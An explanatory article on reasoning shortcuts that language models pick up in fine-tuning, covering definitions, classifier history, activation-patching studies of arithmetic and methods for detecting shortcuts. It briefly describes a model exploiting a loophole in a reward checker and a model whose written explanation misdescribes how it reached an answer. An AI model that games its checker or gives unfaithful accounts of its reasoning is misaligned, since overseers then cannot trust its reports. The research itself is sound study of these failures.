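# Reasoning shortcuts learned in fine-tuning and why they fail on harder problems

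## What a reasoning shortcut is

A reasoning shortcut is a rule a language model learns that is simpler than the reasoning its developers wanted it to learn. The rule gives the right answer on most training problems but fails on harder problems. A model that uses one can score almost perfectly as long as new problems resemble its training problems. Researchers first described the pattern in image and text classifiers. It now matters to anyone who fine-tunes a language model on problems with checkable answers, because such training often rewards only the answer.

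### Fine-tuning and its vocabulary

A language model is a network that first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, narrower set of examples, and "post-training" refers to roughly the same stage.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers or worked solutions supplied by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions, a program checks each one, and training makes the solutions that pass more likely. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes how the program may compare a mathematical answer with a known one or run a suite of tests on code, giving a reward of 1 or 0. RLVR typically starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. The reward usually depends on the final answer,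 though it can also cover steps that a program can check (*Hybrid-LoRA*, 2026). Verma's practitioner's book *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts RLVR with preference tuning, in which a learned model judges the outputs. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls RLVR the method of choice for drawing reasoning out of language models.

Either kind of training can use full fine-tuning, in which every weight (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) may change, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, so that the model computes with W′ = W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, LoRA adds about 3 million trainable weights to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning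 in SFT on small and medium datasets and, even at rank 1, in reinforcement learning on mathematics. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, so equal scores don't show that both methods taught the model the same rule.

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. When a model answers without writing steps, any reasoning it does happens in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. This is called internalised reasoning, or implicit reasoning in many papers. Shortcuts occur both with and without written steps.

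A few more terms describe the training process:

- A run is one complete training of a model with given data, settings and random seed.
- A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as initial weights and the order of the data.
- A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from some point during a run.
- A round is one cycle of a loop in which a model produces solutions and then trains on them. Many papers call it an iteration.

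"Later iterations" can mean later rounds of one self-training loop, where solutions the model wrote in round 2 become training data for round 3, so a shortcut can pass from round to round. It can also mean later versions of a model, such as a version 1.1 that a developer trains from the original pretrained weights on new data. In that case, nothing that version 1.0 learned in fine-tuning carries over to 1.1 unless the developer also trains 1.1 on 1.0's outputs. If a shortcut appears in 1.1 but not in 1.0, the cause may be the new data or just a different random seed.

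### A formal definition

Let f be the intended procedure, the method that gives the right answer at every difficulty, such as carrying out each step in order. Let g be a simpler rule, and let D be the training distribution, the source from which the training problems come. Then g is a shortcut if

g(x) = f(x) for nearly all x drawn from D, but g(x) ≠ f(x) for a large share of harder problems.

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rules for deciding whether a + b ≥ 10. The intended procedure, f, adds the numbers, while the shortcut, g, checks only whether a ≥ 5. If a and b are digits from 0 to 9, the rules agree on 75 of the 100 possible pairs, and a training set containing only those 75 would fit both rules equally well. The sum 6 + 2 is a shortcut-breaking problem, meaning that f and g give different answers. Together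 with 6 + 7, which g gets right, it forms a matched pair, meaning two problems of equal difficulty, only one of which the shortcut solves.

There is less agreement on what "simpler" means. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures it by description length, the number of bits needed to write a rule down. It calls a rule a shortcut if the rule matches the target on every training input and has a shorter description than the target. One example is recognising strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If training covers every string of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a list of those two strings can be shorter than a general method for comparing the blocks. The list fails on 000111 and every longer string of this kind. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts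 how many examples a model needs to learn a rule. Both quantities are hard to measure for a rule inside a large model, so researchers usually name a candidate g and test for it.

Other current definitions differ. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, include any correlation in the training data that may not hold at test time, whether or not it involves reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses "shortcut reasoning" more narrowly, for cases where a model exploits a hint in the prompt or a loophole in the checking program while still writing plausible steps, and tests for it by checking whether the answer fails once the hint or loophole is removed. The definition with f and g can apply even when the checker is flawless and every rewarded answer is correct.

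### Why training loss and in-distribution accuracy miss it

Training loss measures how far a model's outputs are from the targets on the training problems. If g agrees with f on all of these problems, a model that computes g produces the same outputs as one that computes f and has the same loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor f over g. The same holds for the rewards of 1 or 0 in RLVR. Training on worked solutions leaves fewer possible shortcuts, because the model must match the steps as well as the answer, but some remain. The chain-of-thought models of Yang and colleagues were trained on complete written traces and still learned to copy a value from elsewhere in the trace.

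In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new problems drawn the same way as the training problems. If g and f disagree on a share ε of D, a model that computes g perfectly scores 1 − ε. With ε at 0.5%, it makes about five errors in a thousand problems, so it looks like a sound model that makes occasional mistakes. Sampling more answers does not help tell the two apart, because pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, will also be high on D.

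The standard theory of learning gives no protection here. Consider a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new problems from D is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where L is the length in bits of the rule it picked. Take n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01. An intended procedure of 1,000 bits then has a guaranteed error of about 0.7% or less, and a shortcut of 500 bits one of about 0.35%. The shortcut gets the better guarantee, and the guarantee is sound. It just concerns D and nothing else.

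More training data of the same kind does not fix the problem. Chen and colleagues derive that the expected loss on new kinds of problem is at least (1 − η) times a fixed positive amount, where η is the share of the problem space on which the shortcut gives the right answer. This bound does not depend on the number of training examples. The derivation assumes that the model relies on the shortcut, so it explains why a shortcut would persist but cannot show that any particular model has one.

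In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called the general problem underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many predictors with about the same error on held-out data. If those predictors behave differently elsewhere, the held-out score can't be used to tell which one is good. They distinguish this from cases where getting the best score on D requires the misleading cue, such as the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they judged cancerous. Reasoning shortcuts in the sense above are mostly cases of underspecification, because the intended procedure is right on all of D and a model would lose no accuracy there by learning it.

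### Memorised answers, slips and useful heuristics

A model that has memorised answers does well on the training problems and badly on new ones from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies this as overfitting. An ordinary held-out test exposes overfitting, but a model that uses a shortcut passes it. The distinction is less clear when D is tiny. The list containing 01 and 0011 is memorised in every ordinary sense, yet it never fails in distribution, because D holds only 31 strings.

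Ordinary slips, which are errors in carrying out the right procedure, produce scattered wrong answers, but a shortcut's wrong answers are predictable because they equal its output, g(x). Yang and colleagues used this to identify what their models had learned. They trained six-layer transformers on arithmetic expressions with answers from 0 to 9, and arranged the training data so that a value visible in the written trace always equalled the final answer. In-distribution accuracy was 100%. When they broke this link, accuracy fell to 7.0%, and 92.7% of the answers equalled the copied value. Across six such constructions, the share of answers that followed the shortcut ranged from 69.7% to 99.3%. The models were small and the cues were planted, so these results are weak evidence of how often shortcuts arise on their own, but they rule out random error as the explanation.

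Heuristics are the hardest rules to classify as shortcuts or not. Some simple rules work at every difficulty. Checking whether a number's last digit is 0 or 5, for example, always gives the same answer as long division about whether it is divisible by 5, so it is an efficient procedure and not a shortcut. Other rules are crude individually but work in combination. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four pretrained models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It found single neurons that respond to simple patterns. One, for example, raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180 when the result falls in that range. Many such neurons together single out 158. The paper concludes that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised sums, and calls the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It analysed only prompts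 with small numbers that the models completed correctly. Whether the mechanism counts as a shortcut depends on whether it also works for the larger or more unusual sums we want the model to do.

### Two ways for a problem to be harder

A problem can be harder because it needs more steps, or because it has a structure that was rare in training, even if it needs no extra steps. For example, a model that learned to look at the first digit fails on 6 + 2, although that sum is no longer than 6 + 7. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that subtracting a variable is enough to cause errors in chained arithmetic.

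Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, varied both kinds of difficulty. Their models had to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and if-then rules. Depth is the number of successive layers of deduction this takes. Training problems had a depth of at most 6, and tests went up to 12. To vary structure, they trained on problems with randomly sampled rules and tested on problems built around a hierarchy. With training data designed to discourage shortcuts, networks with enough layers came close to chain-of-thought performance on new structures while answering directly. Problems deeper than those in training still required written steps, so success on one kind of difficulty is weak evidence of success on the other.

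Writing out the steps does not guarantee that a model can handle longer problems, however. In a separate experiment by Yang and colleagues, chain-of-thought models scored 99.6% or better on traces up to the training limit of 595 tokens, 79.0% on traces up to 25% longer than the limit, and 24.5% on traces 25% to 50% longer. A drop like this does not by itself show that a model has learned a shortcut, so they went on to plant the cues described above.

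### Early history: classifiers before 2025

The early evidence on shortcuts comes from classifiers, which are programs that assign an image or a text to a category. Geirhos and colleagues collected many of the cases in 2020, including networks that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of images and the other in 1.2%. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third. When the researchers equalised the pneumonia rates in the training data, the gap disappeared, which is good evidence that the difference in rates had caused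 it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* later reported that models for detecting COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. One possible shortcut is to answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. In the standard training set, MNLI, 2,158 examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it, and 133 of those 261 contained a negation, which a model could treat as a separate cue. The paper introduced a test set, HANS, in which the rule often fails. BERT, then a leading language model, scored well on MNLI, but on HANS it correctly answered 0% of the cases that swap subject and object, such as whether "the judge called the lawyer" implies "the lawyer called the judge".

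The result from one BERT model could still have been an accident of a single run, so McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that the runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI problems, but their scores on the subject-object swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

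## How a shortcut replaces step-by-step computation

The BERT experiments measured which answers the models got wrong. Researchers need a task with a known sequence of steps and a way to intervene on the model's activations to find out what a model computes instead of the intended steps. Lin and colleagues had both in their 2025 study of chained arithmetic. They found that the order of the equations in the training data determined whether a model worked through the steps.

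### A model that calculates in steps

A problem in this study looks like "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b, c?". The first equation combines two numbers, and each later one combines a new number with the previous result. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap around after 22. The model has to answer without writing any steps.

Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from random weights. The training set contained every possible one-step problem and 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps. They excluded any test problem that began with a chain of steps found in the training set, so that the model could not reuse a memorised intermediate result.

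When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model scored 100% on new problems of up to five steps, 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step problems. Its success on problems longer than those in training suggests that it learned the intended step-by-step procedure. This evidence is indirect, so the researchers also looked inside the model.

### Activation patching

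Activation patching tests whether a particular place in a network affects the answer. It needs two prompts that differ slightly, such as one that begins "a=1+4" and another that begins "a=6+4", and three passes through the model:

1. Run the original prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the altered prompt and save its activations too.
3. Run the original prompt again, but at one layer and token position overwrite the activations with those from the altered prompt.

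If the output changes, that place carries information the model uses. Lin and colleagues measured the patching effect as

PE = (z_clean − z_patched) / z_clean,

where z is the model's raw score for the correct answer to the original prompt. An effect near 0 means that the place does not matter. They patched blocks of two adjacent layers and two adjacent tokens, on 100 problems.

When they altered only the first number, the effects were concentrated at the end of each equation and appeared in deeper layers with each successive equation. This shows where the information travels. To find out what the information is, they altered the first two equations in two ways. Changing "a=4+6, d=a+5" to "a=4+1, d=a+10" leaves d at 15, while changing it to "a=4+1, d=a+4" makes d equal 9. Patching beyond the second equation had a strong effect when d changed and only a minor one when d stayed the same. The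 model therefore passes on mostly the value of d from that point, rather than the numbers that produced it.

A third test limited each token's attention to a window of recent tokens. An equation takes up six tokens. When a token could attend only to itself and the five before it, the model could no longer solve the problems at all. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous equation.

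Together, these tests are good evidence that this model calculates in steps, but the procedure it learned is narrower than it looks. The training equations are in order, so the variable in each one always refers to the equation just before it. The model can therefore always use the last result and never has to read the variables' names. That rule is correct for this training set, but it would be a shortcut in one where the equations could come in any order.

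### What the model does when the equations are shuffled

The researchers then trained the model on problems with the equations in varying orders. Its accuracy fell even on problem lengths it had trained on. With the test equations in forward order, it scored 100% on problems with two steps, 87% with three, 57% with four and 43% with five.

The errors depended on how many equations subtract a variable, as in "b=3−a", rather than a constant, as in "b=a−3". On four-step problems the model scored 100% when no equation subtracted a variable, 33% when one did, and 8% when two did.

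Some algebra shows why this matters. Every problem of this kind unrolls into a sum of its numbers, each with a plus or minus sign:

answer = Σ sᵢ (−1)^(mᵢ) nᵢ (mod 23).

Here nᵢ is a number in the problem, sᵢ is the sign in front of it in its own equation, and mᵢ counts the later steps that subtract a variable. If no step subtracts a variable, every mᵢ is 0, and the model can add up the numbers with their signs and ignore the variables. For the example above, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct.

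Changing "b=a−3" to "b=3−a" flips the signs of the 6 and the 2, so the answer becomes 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22 modulo 23. To get this right, a model has to work out which equations depend on which. The two problems have the same numbers and the same length, but chaining the numbers solves only the first.

Two other results support this account. A sum is the same in any order, so a model that chains numbers should not be very sensitive to the order of the equations. This model scored 57%, 51% and 53% on four-step problems in forward, reverse and random order. By contrast, the model trained on ordered equations did almost equally well regardless of how many variables it had to subtract.

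Patching provides further evidence for this. Lin and colleagues patched a more accurate 24-layer model, which started from pretrained GPT-2 weights. When the problem contained "a+3", "3+a" or "a−3", patching had an effect only at the numbers and the output, but with "3−a" it also had an effect at the variable's token. This evidence covers only three-step and four-step problems and comes from a different model than the accuracies above. Checking whether the wrong answers equal the chained sum, as Yang and colleagues did for copied values, would be a more direct test.

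### How the average hides the failure

In the generated problems, plus and minus are equally likely, and the variable is equally likely to come before or after the operator, so a quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable. A four-step problem has three steps after the first, which gives the following breakdown.

| Steps that subtract a variable | Share of four-step problems | Accuracy | Contribution to the average |
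|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75³ = 0.422 | 1.00 | 0.422 |
| 1 | 3 × 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.422 | 0.33 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.141 | 0.08 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.25³ = 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

The contributions add up to 0.574, which matches the reported average of 0.57. (The same calculation gives 0.90 for three steps and 0.39 for five, against reported averages of 0.87 and 0.43. Each accuracy comes from only 100 problems, so we would expect some disagreement.)

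The model's 57% score on four-step problems is an average of very uneven results. The model solves 42% of them perfectly but almost always fails when two or more steps subtract a variable. Its accuracy on those is about 8%, not far above the 4% expected from guessing. The average also depends heavily on the mix of problems. If only 5% of the later steps subtracted a variable, the same model would score about 90%.

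This first model fits the definition of a shortcut only loosely, because its rule fails on a large share of the training distribution. A better example comes from a later experiment in the same study, in which Lin and colleagues took the 24-layer pretrained model, doubled the number of templates and then used 500,000 templates for five-step problems. Its accuracy on five-step problems in forward order was 100% with up to two variable subtractions, 92% with three and 47% with four. But only 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, of five-step problems have four, so the model's in-distribution accuracy, weighted by frequency, is 99.4% even though it gets more than half of those problems wrong.

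The paper concludes that more data does not fix the underlying flaw, though its results are a little more encouraging than that. On the hardest problems, the pretrained model scored 5% with the original data, 25% with twice the templates and 47% after the further expansion. Simple chaining cannot explain 92% accuracy on problems with three variable subtractions, so the larger training sets must have taught the model something closer to the intended procedure, or at least a better collection of rules. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer pretrained model from Alibaba, scored between 40% and 69% on the hardest problems after training on the same task, depending on the order of the equations.

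### Removing written steps in stages

If training on answers alone tends to produce shortcuts, one remedy is to teach the written steps first and then remove them. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) developed the standard method, called stepwise internalization, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*.

For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the partial products, 48 + 360, and then the answer, 408. (The actual data puts the lowest digit first.) Training then removes the first token of the working, then the first two, and so on until only the question and the answer are left. At each stage, the model has to compute internally what it previously wrote down.

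Each removal changes the training target abruptly, which made training unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) after each removal to clear its running statistics from the previous stage. They also removed a few extra tokens at random from a small share of examples, so that the model saw some of the next stage before it began. Removing 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8 gave worse results.

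With this method, GPT-2 Small (117 million weights) multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written steps. The same model trained directly on answers scored 0% on that task and 29% on four-digit numbers. Gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Mistral 7B reached 51%, compared with 38% for direct training and 68% with written steps, while Phi-3 3.8B gained only three percentage points over direct training. These are 2024 models, and the results matter now mainly because later work builds on the method.

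High accuracy on new nine-digit problems does not show how the model gets its answers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examined a two-layer model that had learned four-digit multiplication by staged removal. That model scored 100%, while models trained directly scored less than 1%, even with 12 layers.

If a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃ are the digits of the two numbers, lowest first, then digit k of the product depends on

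sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k,

plus a carry from the lower digits. The lowest digit needs one product, but the middle digits need many. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. The model from staged removal responded to the inputs that the arithmetic requires. The directly trained model did not, at least for the middle digits. Attention patterns suggested how the successful model works: its first layer stores products such as a₂b₀ at earlier token positions, and its second layer collects the ones it needs.

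The directly trained model learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest, and never the four in between. This is a failure to learn rather than a hidden shortcut, because ordinary tests expose it at once. When the researchers added a training objective that made the model predict a running sum at each digit, the model reached perfect accuracy without seeing written steps. The network could therefore represent the calculation, but ordinary training on answers had not taught it to do so.

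### What the proof for parity establishes

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a version of staged removal works for parity. In this task, each of n inputs is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The model must learn from examples which k inputs count.

The written steps multiply the k secret inputs in pairs, then multiply those results in pairs, and so on up a binary tree with log₂ k levels. Training removes one level at a time, so a problem with 16 secret inputs takes 4 stages. The theorem states that a transformer with log₂ k layers learns the task this way, with high probability, from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n. Earlier theoretical work showed that gradient-based training with that many examples and no intermediate steps does essentially no better than chance. In an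 experiment with 30 inputs, 16 of them secret, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy, and each layer attended to the correct pairs at its own level of the tree.

This shows that staged removal can make a multi-step procedure learnable when training on answers alone cannot, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models will learn such procedures. Huang and colleagues trained only the attention weights and fixed the other components by hand, including the function that multiplies two inputs and the gates that assign each layer to a level of the tree. The model therefore started with the general form of the solution and had to learn which inputs to combine.

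Parity is also unusual because it offers no useful shortcut. A rule that leaves out even one of the k secret inputs is right exactly half the time. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether staged removal would lead a model to the intended procedure on a task where an easier rule gets most of the answers right, as in the arithmetic of Lin and colleagues. It also doesn't cover inputs longer than those in training.

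### Shortcuts in written steps

Keeping the written steps does not remove the problem. In their planted-cue experiments, Yang and colleagues compared ordinary chain-of-thought models with recursive models, which solve each subproblem in a fresh context and pass back only its answer. Both kinds had the same design, roughly 11 million weights, and the same training expressions, but the chain-of-thought models could see the whole trace at every step, while the recursive models could see only the current subproblem.

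In the copied-value experiment, a subexpression produces a digit z. The main expression raises z to the fourth power and adds a second number, keeping only the last digit. In training, the second number always makes the final answer equal z. If z is 7, for example, 7⁴ ends in 1, the second number is 6, and the answer is 7. A chain-of-thought model can skip this calculation and copy the 7 from earlier in the trace. The recursive model receives only the 1, which could equally have come from a z of 1, 3 or 9. In the test problems, the second number is random, so copying z usually gives the wrong answer.

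Other constructions hid the cue elsewhere. In one, the answer always equalled the last digit of the sum of the first three intermediate results. In another, a true-or-false answer matched whether the answer token fell at an even or odd position in the trace. Across all six constructions, the chain-of-thought models scored 99.7% to 100% on problems like those in training, but 0.3% to 14.7% on problems altered so that the cue no longer gave the answer. The recursive models scored 86.0% to 99.7% on the same altered problems. Each score comes from 300 expressions.

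The recursive models did better because their input did not include the cue, not because they had a bias toward the intended procedure. In some preliminary constructions, the visible part of the problem encoded the hidden value one-to-one, so a recursive model could learn the same shortcut. Yang and colleagues left these constructions out of the comparison to isolate the effect of what is visible to a model. Hiding the rest of the trace helps only if a developer knows which parts of it are irrelevant.

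Suppose a model has learned a rule that uses the whole trace and is shorter than any rule that uses only the current subproblem. The paper also proves that such a model gets at least one step in the training data right within its trace but wrong when it sees the subproblem alone. Giving a model its own subproblems in isolation could therefore expose this kind of shortcut.

Written steps may also fail to describe the calculation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts a study by Lindsey and colleagues of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined features that compute the sum with features that work like a lookup table for "something near 36" plus "something near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. The answer was correct, and the method may well be adequate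 for sums of this size, but someone reading the explanation could not tell that the model had used a lookup table.

### Evidence for real internal steps

Transformers sometimes seem to carry out internal steps even when they could avoid them, despite what the results so far might suggest. The evidence comes from several other experiments, including Lin and colleagues' work on ordered arithmetic and Bai and colleagues' work on a multiplication model.

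Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts that each link two entities by a relation. A two-step question gives an entity and two relations, and the model must find the entity at the end of the chain without naming the one in the middle. The model first memorised its training questions, then learned to answer new combinations of facts that had appeared in two-step training questions. Later still, it could also answer questions whose first fact had appeared in training only on its own.

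Ye and colleagues tested for a middle step by copying the activations that seemed to hold the middle entity from one question into another. If the activations represent that entity, the model should apply the second question's final relation to it. The model did this mostly when the activations were inserted at middle layers, at the token for the first relation, and only after it had begun to answer new combinations. The activations therefore held a result that the model could reuse in a different question, which is hard to explain by memorised question-and-answer pairs.

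However, the model failed whenever the second fact had never appeared as a second step in training, even if it had learned the fact and could use it as a first step. So a model can carry out real intermediate steps without having learned the general procedure.

Changing the training data can discourage fixed associations. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave every symbol a new meaning in each sequence, so a model could not store facts about particular symbols. Their transformers reached nearly perfect accuracy and could handle groups not seen in training. The mechanisms they learned included recognising the identity element, using the group's structure to rule out answers, and copying the answer given earlier in the sequence for the same two symbols in reverse order. Copying in this way is valid only for commutative operations, so even a model with sound symbolic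 methods may rely on rules with a limited range.

The architecture can also help models avoid shortcuts. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) studied models that reason in repeated internal passes instead of words. Although these models were trained without written steps, they generalised well to deeper problems and showed no sign of the shortcuts the researchers tested for. Interventions on one of them showed that it reused and transformed intermediate values from one pass to the next. The tasks were symbolic puzzles, so it is unclear how far the results apply to fine-tuned general-purpose models.

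### Direct answers from pretrained models

Lin and colleagues also gave three-step problems to the leading models of 2024 and told them to answer without writing out any steps. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when no equation subtracted a variable to about 30% when two did. It did better on nine-step problems without such subtractions than on three-step problems with two, so structure mattered more than length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also did much worse as the number of variable subtractions rose. Because these scores are from 2024 models, they are little evidence of what current models can do, and they don't measure what the tested models could do with written steps.

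*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, November 2026) looks more closely at how Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model from 2024, answers directly. Merin first tested questions such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which the model answers without writing the name of the country. When Merin replaced only the part of the activations that encodes the country with the corresponding part from another question, the model gave the other country's capital 79 percentage points more often than after a random replacement. This is good evidence that the model identifies the country as an internal step.

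The result for arithmetic was different. The problems had two steps, such as b = 5 − 2 followed by a = 4 + b, and Merin examined cases in which the model gave the correct value of a without writing out b. Merin replaced the activations between the equation for b and the end of the prompt with those from another problem. If the model had worked out b early and carried it forward, the answer should have changed to match, but it did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Replacing the activations at one of the original numbers changed the answer in 88% to 90% of cases. The model was evidently still relying on the original numbers when it produced the answer.

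We would expect this result from a model that chains numbers directly, but it does not prove that Qwen2.5-7B works this way. The model could instead read the numbers at the last position and carry out both steps there, in successive layers. It may also weakly calculate the final answer early on, since the replacement produced the other problem's answer 8% of the time when the two problems had different answers.

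The study also shows that a model may not use an intermediate value that can be read from its activations. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read such values, could read b at the last token of the prompt with up to 58% accuracy, but replacing the activations there did not change the answer as expected if the model were using b from that token. In the question about capitals, the country was readable at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy, yet replacing everything at that token had no effect on the answer. Ye and colleagues found the same gap during training, when a readout method recovered the middle entity 92% of the time even before the model could answer any new two-step questions. Only an intervention such as patching can test whether a model uses a value.

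## Why correct answers do not rule out a shortcut

If a shortcut and the intended procedure give the same output on a problem, neither the loss in SFT nor the reward in RLVR can distinguish them. RLVR may also reward a shortcut that gives a wrong answer, if its checking program accepts that answer.

### Looking for shortcuts in the gradients

For every training example, SFT computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example. Cao and colleagues, whose addition task was the first example of a shortcut above, define a shortcut-promoting example as one whose gradient aligns poorly with the average gradient on a validation set and comes mostly from the tokens of the final answer rather than the written steps.

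If g_s is the gradient of an example s and g_V is the average gradient on the validation set, the alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

A(s) = (g_s · g_V) / (‖g_s‖ ‖g_V‖).

The concentration, R(s), is the answer tokens' share of the gradient norms, summed over all output tokens. With the paper's settings, the two combine into

S(s) = max(0, 0.3 − A(s)) + max(0, R(s) − 0.5),

and the example counts in training with weight e^(−3S). An example with an alignment of 0.1 and a concentration of 0.8 has S = 0.5, so its weight is about 0.22.

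The method also removes the component along g_V from the gradients of poorly aligned examples. If a gradient opposes g_V, this cancels a step in the wrong direction. But a gradient with an alignment of 0.1 also falls below the threshold, and in that case the method removes the part that would have helped.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3.2 million weights and three synthetic tasks. On shortcut-breaking problems, average accuracy was 19.4% after ordinary SFT and 87.9% with the new method. This large gain does not mean that the gradients identified the shortcut.

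For the most part, using the definition requires already knowing what the shortcut gets wrong. All 500 validation problems in each task follow the true rule, so the information about which rule is right comes from the validation set. If the validation set were an ordinary held-out set, on which the shortcut works as well as in training, shortcut examples would align well with g_V and keep their full weight. Concentration does not depend on the validation set, but it is a weak sign of a shortcut. It equals 1 for every example if the training data contain only answers, and it will be high for any model that already writes the steps well but still gets answers wrong.

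Better detection does not explain the full method's gain. The score had an F1 (a measure of detection accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.64, while a simple filter that removes the examples the model is most confident about reached 0.69. A version of the method that only reweighted examples had a higher F1, 0.85, but scored 40.1% on the shortcut-breaking problems. None of the eleven methods compared simply adds the validation problems to the training data, so we don't know how much of the gain doing so would achieve.

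It is also unclear whether ordinary SFT failed here. The paper describes 70% of the training examples as following the shortcut rule and 30% as following the true rule. If the shortcut supplied the labels for the 70%, most of the labels for problems such as 6 + 2 were wrong, and a model had to learn the shortcut to minimize its loss. Ordinary SFT's 3.2% accuracy on shortcut-breaking sums is consistent with this. The method may still be useful for applying a small trusted dataset to a larger, less reliable one, but developers can't use it to find out whether an unknown shortcut exists.

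### Partial-input tests

A partial-input test requires less prior knowledge. The tester removes a part of the problem that the intended procedure needs and checks whether the model still answers correctly more often than it would by guessing. If it does, the rest of the problem contains a clue that the model can use. The tester has to know which part is necessary, but not what the clue is.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) applied this test to language models that take video as input in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*. Their training set came from Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a collection of short clips of simple actions. Each question offers up to four descriptions of different actions with the same objects, such as moving something left or moving it right, so a model should need the video to choose between them.

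The researchers first removed the training questions that their main base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could answer without the video. The model answered each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and they removed the question if all three answers were correct. This "blind filtering" removed 10.4% of the training questions. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the remaining questions, about 57,000, and tested it on SSv2 and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and differently worded questions. They filtered both test sets in the same way.

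| Test set | Model | Video and text | Text only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | Base | 49.1% | 19.3% | 25.7% |
| SSv2 | Fine-tuned | 89.6% | 49.8% | 25.7% |
| Perception Test | Base | 61.1% | 21.3% | 33.3% |
| Perception Test | Fine-tuned | 61.1% | 38.3% | 33.3% |

Fine-tuning did not change ordinary accuracy on Perception Test, but accuracy when the model was given only the text rose by 17.0 percentage points. Shin and colleagues attribute the whole rise to a shortcut that fine-tuning added.

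That probably overstates the case for this benchmark. The base model scores below chance on text alone because the filter removed questions it tended to get right. Each question in the original set has three options (*Perception Test 2025*, 2026), so guessing scores about 33%. A fine-tuned model that lost the base model's tendencies and guessed at random would therefore gain 12 points without any shortcut. Only the remaining five points are above chance. The SSv2 result is much stronger because the fine-tuned model scores 24 points above chance without the video.

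Without the video, the fine-tuned model still answered Perception Test questions confidently. Its uncertainty over the options, measured as entropy, was 33% of the maximum, compared with about 82% for the base model. It was evidently applying some rule to the text rather than guessing at random, even though the rule was right only slightly more often than chance.

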